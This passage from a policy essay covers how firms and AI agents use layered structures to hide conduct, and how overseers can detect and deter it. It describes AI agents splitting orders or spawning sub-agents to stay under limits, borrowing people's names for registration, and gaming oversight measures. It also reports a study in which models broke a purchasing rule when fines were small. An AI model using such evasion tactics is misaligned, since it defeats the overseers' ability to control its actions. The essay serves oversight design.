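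The method assumes that the analysts' language is a fair benchmark, but managers can influence that language. A manager who draws analysts into technical language raises the benchmark, and the method then counts some obfuscation as information. The obfuscation part also includes anything the prediction missed, such as a habit of speaking in long sentences. The later study accounts for such habits by comparing each company with itself over time.

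Overseers could use the same idea for structures. For a bank, the benchmark might be the number of subsidiaries that similar banks have, although this fails if those banks are hiding things too. For an AI agent, an overseer can get a better benchmark by giving the same task to a second agent whose training never rewarded hiding. If the first agent uses twelve companies and the second uses two, the ten extra companies need an explanation.

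### Four tests of purpose

Agents trying to stay under a threshold tend to leave a cluster just below it, as happened with the Japanese companies and Czech contracts. An outsider needs only a list of sizes to look for such a cluster. But honest conduct can produce one too, since sellers who know their customers' approval limits may set prices just under them. An agent can also avoid leaving a cluster by placing a few extra orders of varied sizes. To spend $60,000 under a $10,000 limit, a purchasing agent needs at least seven orders, or about nine if it varies their size between $4,000 and $9,000.

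An overseer can also look for a simpler structure with the same economic result and calculate how much more the agent paid for the one it chose. The extra cost of Repo 105 revealed Lehman's motive in this way. The extra cost is harder to interpret when a structure has several benefits. Suppose a chain of companies costs $10,000 a year more than a single company and saves $7,000 in tax. The other $3,000 might have bought secrecy or protection from lawsuits. The test also misses secrecy that adds no cost. Conduits saved banks money, so an overseer would have found no extra cost. As AI makes companies cheaper to run, the price of secrecy may become too small to notice.

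The timing of a change can also be revealing, as when conduits grew again after the 2004 decision on their capital treatment. However, honest firms also reorganize when rules change, sometimes because the new rule requires it. An AI agent that learned to split orders during training may keep splitting them out of habit after its owner removes the limit. An overseer who saw no change might then wrongly conclude that the limit had never caused the splitting.

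Random deep audits don't rely on outward signs, so an agent can't escape them by changing how it looks. They can also show how common engineered complexity is, which the other tests can't do on their own. But an overseer needs many audits to find engineered complexity when it is rare. If 1 percent of structures are engineered to hide, 100 random audits have more than a one in three chance of finding none. Each audit must also follow links to other companies, or it will find nothing wrong at any of the twelve lenders.

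### Why most flags are wrong

Deep audits are expensive, so most overseers use a cheaper test to decide where to look. Suppose 100 of 10,000 structures are engineered to hide something, and the test flags 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It then flags 80 engineered structures and 990 others, so only about 7.5 percent of its 1,070 flags are correct.

An overseer who punished the agent behind every flagged structure would punish about twelve honest agents for each guilty one. The same test is quite good for choosing what to audit, because an inspector who audits only flagged structures finds an engineered one in about one of every 13 audits, compared with one in 100 when choosing structures at random.

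The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 10 percent of structures are engineered | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| The test wrongly flags only 1 percent | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| A second, independent test must confirm each flag | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Agents adapt, and the test catches only 20 percent | 20 | 990 | 2% |

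A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. In practice the errors are often related, because a large international bank looks complicated by almost any measure. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false flags, only 11 percent of the flags raised by both tests would be right.

Testing where hiding is common helps more. If three quarters of a group are suspect, as with the Czech construction contracts just below the threshold, 96 percent of the same test's flags would be right. An overseer with a mediocre test should therefore narrow the search first, for example to contracts near a threshold that went to companies with anonymous owners.

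### Rejoining what an agent has split

An overseer who can reconstruct the whole arrangement from its parts has less need to guess why it was split up. The regulator in the lending example mainly needs to know that one developer owes $240 million to twelve companies with the same owner, whatever the reason for using twelve.

To add up records from several countries, a regulator must know which ones concern the same company. It can match them by Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and digits that follows an international standard. If every bank had recorded Archegos's swaps under one such code and sent the records to one regulator, a single query would have given the total. The LEI system also records a company's parent, but it generally defines the parent as the firm that includes the company in its accounts. Banks designed many conduits to stay out of the banks' accounts,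 so the system could easily miss the links between those conduits and the banks.

Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, points out that a legal entity identifier (LEI) identifies a company but doesn't show how much to trust it. A newer version, the verifiable LEI, adds digital credentials for the company's officers. Kurz proposes going further and trusting a company only as much as the evidence about the people behind it allows. If a company has a perfect registration but its director only emailed a copy of a passport, others should trust the company no more than they trust the copy.

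Registers of beneficial owners are supposed to name the people who ultimately own or control companies. The United States began collecting this information in January 2024 for a register that is closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. An American who owns twelve Delaware lenders therefore has nothing to file.

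The European Union kept its registers open to supervisors but restricted public access. In November 2022 its highest court struck down a rule that had opened them to the general public. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. It set a July 2026 deadline for member states to apply the new rules.

European registers generally list people who own at least 25 percent of a company or otherwise control it. Five partners with 20 percent each can therefore stay off the list if none has control, and the company may name a senior manager instead. A register also depends on what companies report. Even so, the owner of the twelve lenders would have to either disclose the ownership or make a false statement, which is much easier to punish.

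Consolidated supervision covers only companies that the supervisor counts as part of the group. It would not have revealed Archegos's total position, because Archegos was a client of its banks and did not belong to any of their groups.

When no register shows the links between companies, an analyst can look for them with network analysis, drawing companies as points, connecting those that share an address, a director or a bank account, and looking for groups with unusually many connections. One shared feature is weak evidence, as the 500 million false matches in the tax office's register of a million firms showed. Requiring two independent shared features leaves about 500,000 false matches, and requiring three leaves about 500. Real features are rarely so independent, since firms in the same town often share both an accountant and a bank.

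Flows of money can be better evidence because they are harder to explain as coincidence. If a payment leaves one company, passes through three others and returns to the first, the loop may reveal a loan that the group repaid with its own money, as BCCI did. A program can find such a loop quickly once it has records of every payment, but each bank usually has only its own customers' records, so the main obstacle is getting the data into one place.

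### Tying AI agents to a responsible person

An AI agent can start copies of itself and recruit other agents, so overseers need to link the agents' actions to one another and to someone accountable for them. A registry could give every agent an identifier and list the person or company responsible for it. The agent would present its identifier whenever it signed a contract or made a payment, and a log would record the action under that identifier.

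The log also has to show which agent started which. Suppose a purchasing agent starts five others, and each of those starts five more, making 31 in all. If each spends $9,000, none reaches the $10,000 limit, but together they spend $279,000. An overseer with a complete log can trace all of it to the purchasing agent. If the log doesn't show who started one of those first five agents, the overseer's total will leave out the $54,000 spent by that agent and the five it started.

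It may be hard to identify who is responsible even when nobody is trying to hide. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that runs from the developer of a model to the firms that adapt it and then to the business that uses it. No one in the chain has all the relevant information. Developers know the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, and the business using it may never hear about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the business as the main responsible party but regulate the other firms too.

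Kurz also wants a human or a company to be responsible for every machine, and would require more proof of identity for more consequential actions. A contact address might be enough for minor actions, for example. This protects privacy and saves effort, but an agent could get around it by dividing one important action into many minor ones and using a different contact address for each. To prevent this, the system would have to add up the minor actions for each responsible person, which requires knowing who that person is from the start. A reasonable compromise might be to reveal the person's identity only to the program that adds up the actions.

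An agent's own explanations are a poor substitute for a log. Reed and colleagues note that a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning whether or not that account is true. A log is more reliable if it comes from the systems the agent deals with, such as the bank that made a payment, and if the agent can't edit it.

Registration works best when an unregistered agent can't do much. Arbel and colleagues would achieve this by giving no legal effect to actions by agents without a certificate. Banks and cloud providers could have a similar effect by refusing to serve unregistered agents. However, a registry doesn't show whether the listed person controls the agent. Paying a thousand people to lend their names to one agent each would attract less suspicion than paying one person to lend a name to all of them, because each person would look like an ordinary user.

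### A complexity score that banks can lower

Overseers could measure complexity and penalize agents for it without having to judge its purpose. Banking regulators have done something like this since the financial crisis. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories, one of which is complexity. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital.

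The complexity category has three equally weighted indicators. One covers securities that a bank holds for trading or might sell, and another covers assets so hard to value that banks have to rely on estimates. The third is the notional amount (the sum used to calculate payments) of derivatives that banks trade directly with each other and with clients. None of the indicators counts companies, layers of ownership or countries, so the score is a poor measure of structural complexity. A bank could double its number of subsidiaries without changing its score.

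Banks have also learned to lower the score. Each indicator depends on a bank's share of the world total, and most of the data describe a single day at the end of the financial year. Suppose a bank with a score of 235 holds €40 trillion of the world's €600 trillion of these derivatives, which contributes about 44 points. If the bank cuts its holding to €30 trillion before the year ends, the contribution falls to about 33 points and the score drops to 224, just under the limit of 230. Its extra capital requirement would then fall from 1.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a reduction of €2.5 billion if those assets are €500 billion.

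Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks do this, using quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. Many banks do less business in late December anyway, and other rules also use year-end data. The researchers therefore compared banks whose scores were close to a limit with banks that had less to gain, before and after the capital requirement began to take effect in 2016. The two groups behaved broadly alike before then. Afterwards, the banks close to a limit cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end than the other banks did.

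Naylor and colleagues attribute year-end cuts of about €30 trillion, or 5 percent of global activity, to the scoring system. That is roughly half of the total fall they observed, a large response to an indicator that makes up only a fifteenth of the score. Banks that faced a higher requirement from national regulators, and so gained nothing from a lower global score, seemed to cut less on average. The evidence for repos was similar but weaker.

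The banks that cut the most expected to be just below a limit, and they tended to finish with room to spare. A bank can't predict its score exactly because the score depends on what other banks report. This is a real case of agents leaving a safety margin, which makes the cluster below a threshold harder to see. American banks also use a second method with fixed coefficients, which makes their scores easier to predict. Under that method, the Federal Reserve has observed scores clustering near the upper limit of each band, especially at year-end.

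*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) found larger year-end reductions at banks whose balance sheets are easier to adjust. This can distort the ranking because the scores are relative, so a bank that can't adjust looks more important than it is. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of these reductions, and that three of them avoided the list of globally important banks.

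Using averages over the whole year would remove most of the benefit. If the bank in the example holds €30 trillion on ten of 250 business days and €40 trillion on the rest, its average is €39.6 trillion, only 1 percent less than usual. To lower the average to €30 trillion, it would actually have to do a quarter less of this business over the year.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window-dressing "unacceptable" and proposed measures against it. The scores the committee published in 2025 still used year-end data. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed daily averages for derivatives and other items that banks can adjust quickly, and monthly averages for items such as hard-to-value assets. It also proposed narrower bands, so a small reduction in the score would save less capital. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal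 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the new framework.

Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected to the Basel proposal. They correctly noted that the study by Naylor and colleagues covers only derivatives and repos, and argued that it therefore doesn't justify averaging every indicator. But if regulators averaged only those two items, banks would have a reason to look for savings in the others. Regulators may also collect data from fewer banks in future, under a higher reporting threshold of €350 billion described in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

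A complexity score for AI agents would have the same weakness if it relied on occasional snapshots, but overseers with continuous logs could average the score over time instead.

### Supervisors with their own AI

Many of these methods require someone to read far more data than human staff can manage. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is preparing to supervise about 60,000 businesses for money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, drawing on a billion rows of data a day. If only one row in a million caused a false alarm, there would still be 1,000 false alarms a day.

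*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of automated oversight. Software beside each AI model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and each firm would run a second layer that combines reports from all its models. Regulators would run agents that look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. The regulators' layer matters most for split activity, since it could detect a position spread over several banks. But the data it receives would be anonymous. Unless every firm used the same identifying code for the same client, a position split across six banks would appear as six unrelated positions.

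In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI helps firms find and exploit gaps in the rules faster than human supervisors can respond. For example, AI could find a way to get the same economic result with a lower capital charge. Penalties and damaged reputations also don't deter an algorithm. They expect supervisors to fall further behind because they have less money than banks and compete with them for the same experts.

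They recommend that supervisors use AI in their core work and connect it directly to private firms' AI systems, so that the supervisors' AI can test how the firms' systems would respond. Authorities that can't legally share data could use federated learning, in which each one trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's weights. This could help them all recognize suspicious lenders. But it would not reveal the developer's $240 million debt, because each country's records would stay in that country and nobody would add them up. To find the debt, the authorities would need to share totals by borrower or owner.

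Danielsson and Uthemann don't measure how fast either side moves, but other evidence fits their view. The model in SocioHack found most of the known loopholes in just ten rounds of training, even though the simulated regulator reacted faster than any real one could. Lehman used Repo 105 for about seven years, and no regulator stopped it.

Supervisors can search a rule for gaps before it takes effect, an advantage the argument leaves out. They wouldn't find them all. If a draft has ten loopholes and a search has a 61 percent chance of finding each one, it finds all ten less than 1 percent of the time. But the loopholes that one AI system misses are probably harder for a similar system to find too, so an imperfect search can still make the rules much safer. Supervisors need a model about as capable as those the firms use, because a weaker one would leave many gaps that only the firms could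 find.

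## Deterring complexity that serves to hide

An overseer who has found a suspicious structure still needs to make such structures unprofitable. In the layer model, an agent's choice depends on its gain from a forbidden act, the chance of detection, the penalty, and the cost of each added layer. Lawmakers have tried to change all four, mostly in tax law.

### Taking away the gain

Substance-over-form rules remove the gain from using complexity to hide. The agent may keep its companies and contracts, but they are disregarded in calculating what it owes. American courts developed one such rule, the economic substance doctrine, over several decades, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving that tax.

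*Knetsch v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1960, is an early example of this reasoning. In December 1953 Karl Knetsch, who was 60, bought annuity bonds from a Texas insurance company for just over $4 million. The bonds would pay him an income from the age of 90. Knetsch paid $4,000 and borrowed the rest from the same company. The bonds grew by 2.5 percent a year and the loan cost 3.5 percent, so the deal was certain to lose money before tax.

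In the two tax years in dispute, Knetsch paid the company $294,570, nearly all of it as interest, and took back $203,000 by borrowing against the bonds' growth. The company kept the other $91,570, in effect as a fee. Deducting the interest would have saved about $233,000 in tax, for a profit of roughly $142,000. The Court refused the deductions because Knetsch had nothing else of substance to gain. The extra borrowing would have cut the bonds' eventual payments from about $90,000 a month to $43.

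Knetsch therefore lost the fee and also owed the tax. Congress had already passed a specific rule against such deals, but it covered only annuities bought after March 1, 1954, so the general principle applied to a deal that the rule did not cover. Since 2010, a transaction that fails the economic substance test has also carried a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

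Other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it complies with every specific provision. The British rule, introduced in 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. This narrow test rarely surprises honest taxpayers, but it lets many mildly artificial schemes through. A broader test catches more of them, but a company with a genuine but unusual deal may have to pay for a legal opinion or give up the deal.

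The American test should work fairly well on AI agents, even those with no provable purpose. Having no purpose besides saving tax counts against the taxpayer, and the question about economic position can be answered without evidence of the agent's reasoning.

But a substance rule can cancel only benefits that the law grants. In the lending example, a better-informed regulator would have stopped the lending to a developer, but the rule couldn't take back what the owner had earned from that developer. The rule also has no effect until somebody sees the whole structure.

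### Precise rules and broad standards

Precise rules are easier to follow than general principles but also easier to get around. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the government replaced the data-rate test with limits based on computing power, and the new rule covered the A800.

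The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write, because officials settle the details in advance, while standards cost more to apply, because somebody has to settle them in each case. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $100 per case to apply, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $10,000 per case to apply. The standard is cheaper up to about 450 cases, so standards suit rare conduct.

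AI agents could make odd structures common. If 10,000 agents each devise a different one, applying the standard to all of them costs $100 million, and each agent can carry on until a court reaches its case.

AI could also make standards cheaper to apply. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models judged whether conduct was negligent much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it cost. A tax authority could use such a model to give companies a quick opinion on a planned deal. However, an agent with unlimited access to the same model could submit variations until one passed, and the standard would then be as easy to get around as a precise rule. To discourage this, the authority could charge for each request or record the failed ones.

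### Duties to disclose schemes

Disclosure laws raise the chance of detection by making people report a scheme before anyone investigates it. Britain's DOTAS regime, introduced in 2004, requires promoters to describe a tax scheme to the tax authority if it has certain features, such as a demand for confidentiality or a fee linked to the tax saved. The authority gives the scheme a number, which users put on their tax returns.

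The European Union adopted a similar reporting duty for cross-border arrangements, known as DAC6, in 2018. Advisers generally have 30 days to report, and national authorities share the reports. One criterion comes close to a legal definition of engineered complexity. It covers ownership chains that pass through foreign entities without real business activity, adequate staff or premises, and that make the beneficial owner unidentifiable. The duty applies even if saving tax was not the chain's main benefit. An honest AI-run company would also have no staff, so regulators would have to rely on the other parts of the definition to exclude it.

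The evidence that disclosure reduces avoidance is mixed. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that DOTAS had helped the government change the law and stop some kinds of avoidance. But it had done little to reduce the use of highly contrived schemes, and promoters had disclosed more than 100 new ones in each of the previous four years. Official estimates of the tax lost to avoidance later fell, although by then Britain also had a general anti-avoidance rule and, from 2014, a power to demand disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes before a court had ruled. Disclosure made that power usable, but we can't tell how much of the fall disclosure caused. There is even less evidence on DAC6. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had no common system for measuring whether its rules against corporate tax avoidance worked.

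For honest users, the burden of disclosure is mainly paperwork. Nervous advisers also report harmless deals to be safe, which makes the important reports harder to find.

When an AI agent designs a structure itself, there is no adviser to report it. Both regimes can put the reporting duty on the taxpayer instead, but a company can report only what it recognizes as a scheme. The company couldn't rely on the agent to identify one, since the model in SocioHack failed to flag most of its own exploits. An objective trigger would work better, such as requiring the company to report whenever its agent forms more than three entities in a year.

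### Approval in advance and rewards for simplicity

In 2013, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed that a government agency approve new financial products before they go on sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The agency would ask whether people were likely to use a product more for insurance than for gambling. American exchanges faced a similar requirement until 2000, when they no longer had to show that a new futures contract served an economic purpose.

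Prior approval keeps a complicated product from earning money while regulators work out what it does, but it also makes honest users wait. Suppose firms propose 100 products a year, of which 90 would each benefit their users by $10 million a year and ten would each cause a loss of $200 million. A year-long review that stops eight of the harmful ones prevents $1.6 billion of losses and costs honest users $900 million. If only four of the 100 were harmful and the review stopped the same share, it would prevent $640 million of losses and cost honest users $960 million. Prior approval therefore makes most sense for products that can do great damage.

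It also depends on who approves. Weather derivatives would probably pass Posner and Weyl's test, as they should. But before 2007, bank regulators knew how conduits worked and still let banks hold less capital against them, so an approval agency might well have done the same.

Governments can also make simple structures cheaper instead of forbidding complex ones. Since January 2019, the EU has had a label for "simple, transparent and standardised" securitizations. Among other conditions, a labelled securitization must contain loans of a similar kind and no slices of earlier securitizations. A conduit can get the label only if its sponsoring bank openly covers all its credit and liquidity risks, which rules out the kind of guarantee that hid banks' exposure before 2007.

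In return, investors such as banks need less capital. For a €100 million senior slice, the minimum falls from about €1.2 million to €0.8 million. If capital costs 5 percentage points more than debt, that saves €20,000 a year. This might persuade an honest bank to simplify, but it would do little to persuade one hiding a large loss.

The label has covered a substantial minority of European issuance, but the overall market has stayed far smaller than before the financial crisis. Honest users have to document that they meet the conditions, and investors have to check. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the rules on securitization, partly because compliance cost so much.

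### Training agents to obey the law

All these remedies leave the agent free to decide whether breaking a rule is worth it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Fordham Law Review, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their owners would benefit. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their owners. An AI henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

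The law would impose duties on the agents without giving them rights or legal personhood. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this status the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe uses the example of a knife to answer the objection that an agent is only a tool. We blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

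O'Keefe's proposal is firmest about criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and doesn't ask agents to obey every law perfectly. It is also firmest about agents that work for governments, where officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. These agents would have to pass a test of their obedience to the law before anyone could deploy them. O'Keefe is more cautious about private agents because requiring approval for them could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

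The main weakness of relying on law-following agents here is that much of the complexity that serves to hide is legal. An agent that followed the letter of the law would not file a false statement of ownership, but it could still found twelve lenders and split loans among them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether law-following agents should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose. An agent that went by purpose would refuse to split the loans, because the reporting rule exists to reveal large debts. But it would also have to guess at the purposes of thousands of other rules, and its owner might lose deals that a court would have allowed. The workshop's participants pointed out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

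*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI that knows all the world's laws and financial data and aims for "maximum profit legally". The AI would probably find loopholes that humans couldn't understand. The article concludes that sanctions would fail against such an AI. It considers agents that see themselves as bound by the law a possible alternative, but warns that they would be hard to build and that agents tend to game the measurements meant to verify such traits.

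Current models do not reliably follow simple rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a vendor for toner cartridges. A state regulation called for vendors with an environmental certificate on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

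When the prompt stated the rule as a command and didn't mention enforcement, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 percent of the time and its Gemma 4 48 percent. Stating a small fine seems to have led some models to treat it as a fee for breaking the rule. With a larger fine and a likely audit, Gemini again complied every time.

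Telling a model that another company had been fined worked better. In one setting, it raised the compliance of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8 to 92 percent. Deadlines lowered compliance. When the user was in a hurry, the rule was worded as plain information, and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. The other eleven models complied between 0 and 45 percent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents similarly tend to put their task ahead of legal limits.

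Okamoto and colleagues tested mostly inexpensive models and relied on instructions in a prompt, whereas O'Keefe wants obedience built into the agent. Their results show that writing the law into the prompt is not enough, but they don't rule out law-following agents. The models also broke the rule openly, mentioning it in their reasoning for 96 percent of the violations. They could only pick from five vendors, so they couldn't split the order into pieces below $1,000. Adding that option would be an easy way to test whether a law-abiding model also respects a rule's purpose.

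### A human behind every company

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want every company that is chartered or does business in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for its conduct, so that the law can hold a human accountable. They also suggest updating international anti-money-laundering standards so that banks would refuse companies without such a person.

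Even Argentina's plan for AI-run companies includes something similar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the government's bill makes human shareholders optional. But the most autonomous type of company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That wording may not cover the company's later debts.

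The requirement would cost most honest companies little, because they already have a human in charge, but it could cost a group with many companies a great deal. *Human Indignity* estimates that forming a company takes as little as an hour and $70 in some jurisdictions. At that price, a thousand companies would cost $70,000. If each company needed its own accountable human, and each person charged $50,000 a year for the risk, the group would pay $50 million a year. But if one person could sign for all thousand, the group would pay only $50,000 a year, so the law would have to limit how many companies a person may answer for.

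Heavy penalties for posing as the responsible human are useful because they make each extra company more expensive. But desperate people may still do it for little money, and punishing them wouldn't harm the agent. Requiring the listed person to have real control of the company partly solves this, because an overseer can test for it, for example by asking that person to stop a payment and checking whether it stops.

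Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read. Some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder for humans to follow, perhaps partly because these can be more efficient, so a ban might make honest developers' models perform somewhat worse. But it would give courts evidence of what an agent was trying to do. Readable reasoning would have exposed nearly all the violations that Okamoto and colleagues recorded. It would be less useful against an agent that splits orders out of habit, because such an agent has no hidden plan to write down. An agent that lost reward whenever its notes mentioned a breach might also learn not to mention breaches.

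### Liability when the agent has little to lose

Courts already resist attempts to blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

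California's AB 316 removes a similar excuse by barring defendants from blaming the AI, but the victim still has to show who was at fault and how the harm happened. This is hard if the agent acted through a chain of companies. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

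Liability deters an agent only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a forbidden act is worth 100 to an agent, the chance of detection is one half, and the agent moves the proceeds out of reach before anyone can seize them. The table compares an agent with 1,000 in assets and one with 50.

| What happens on detection | Expected payoff with assets of 1,000 | Expected payoff with assets of 50 |
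|---|---|---|
| A fine of 400 | −100 | 75 |
| A fine of 800 | −300 | 75 |
| A fine of 400, and the law cancels the gain | −150 | 25 |
| A fine of 400 from a deposit paid in advance | −100 | −100 |

Raising the fine doesn't deter the poorer agent, which can't pay even the smaller one. Canceling the gain reduces that agent's profit without removing it, and works only when the law can cancel the gain, as with a tax deduction. A deposit deters both agents equally, but every honest agent would have to set aside 400 too. Insurance would tie up less money, but some of the workshop's participants doubted that it would make agents safer, because that would require insurers to price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and cyber insurance seems not to have improved security much.

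Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter an agent that has no body or feelings, as long as it obstructs the agent's goals. A court could take away an agent's license or computing power as well as its money. This would be a serious loss for an agent with a long-term business, but would hardly affect one that can finish its task within an hour or continue through a copy elsewhere.

For an agent that can't go to prison and owns almost nothing, the most promising remedies are therefore those that act before the harm or hold someone else responsible. Prior approval and refusal by banks can stop the agent from acting, while developer liability and the accountable human let courts punish someone other than the agent. O'Keefe reaches a similar conclusion about lawless agents, partly because companies can arrange to have no assets to pay a judgment.

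### When both sides use AI

Firms and regulators can both use AI to look for gaps in the law, but firms have several advantages. They can search privately, while regulators have to publish their rules. A firm needs only one gap, and it can keep profiting from it while a court considers the case. Many old laws have also remained effective mainly because it cost too much to pay a lawyer to find their gaps, and cheap legal advice removes that protection.

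Regulators have an advantage because they set the rules. They can forbid everything except a list of permitted activities, create a specialist tribunal for disputes about new structures, or spend six months testing a rule before announcing it. A strict licensing system leaves little room for clever structures because there are few ways to qualify. It could work for the handful of firms that train very large AI models, but it would stop a great deal of honest business if it applied to every company.

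Governments might also get the strongest AI models before the firms they regulate, which could give tax offices a lead over most taxpayers. But governments wouldn't have this lead over AI developers, who have their own newest models before anyone else. The lead would also shrink after a rule took effect, since firms could search its unchanged text for loopholes with each new generation of models. Firms probably have the advantage under most existing laws, but regulators could have it in a few important areas if they prepare.

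Testing draft rules with loophole-finding models takes fewer resources than any other form of preparation. The main objection is that a patch may forbid a loophole as worded but leave its mechanism intact, as often happened in SocioHack. How much this matters depends on how often a patch leads to a new loophole. Suppose a draft has ten loopholes, each round of testing finds 61 percent of those that remain, and the drafters patch every one they find. After five rounds, about 0.4 loopholes remain on average if one patch in five leads to a new loophole, and about seven remain if nine in ten do.

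Drafters should therefore write patches that target effects, such as a ban on any payment from a drug company to a rival that is delaying a cheaper medicine. But this ban would also forbid a genuine supply agreement between the two companies. A second model could write hundreds of honest contracts, and the drafters could count how many the patch would ban. If it banned too many, they could exempt contracts whose price an independent valuer had confirmed.

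A company can test its own limits in the same way before it deploys a purchasing agent. It could give a copy of the agent simulated money and a draft limit of $10,000 per order, then watch for orders split to stay under the limit. If a monthly spending limit stopped the splitting but the agent began leasing machines for their whole working lives instead of buying them, the company could count leases toward the monthly total before it spent any real money.
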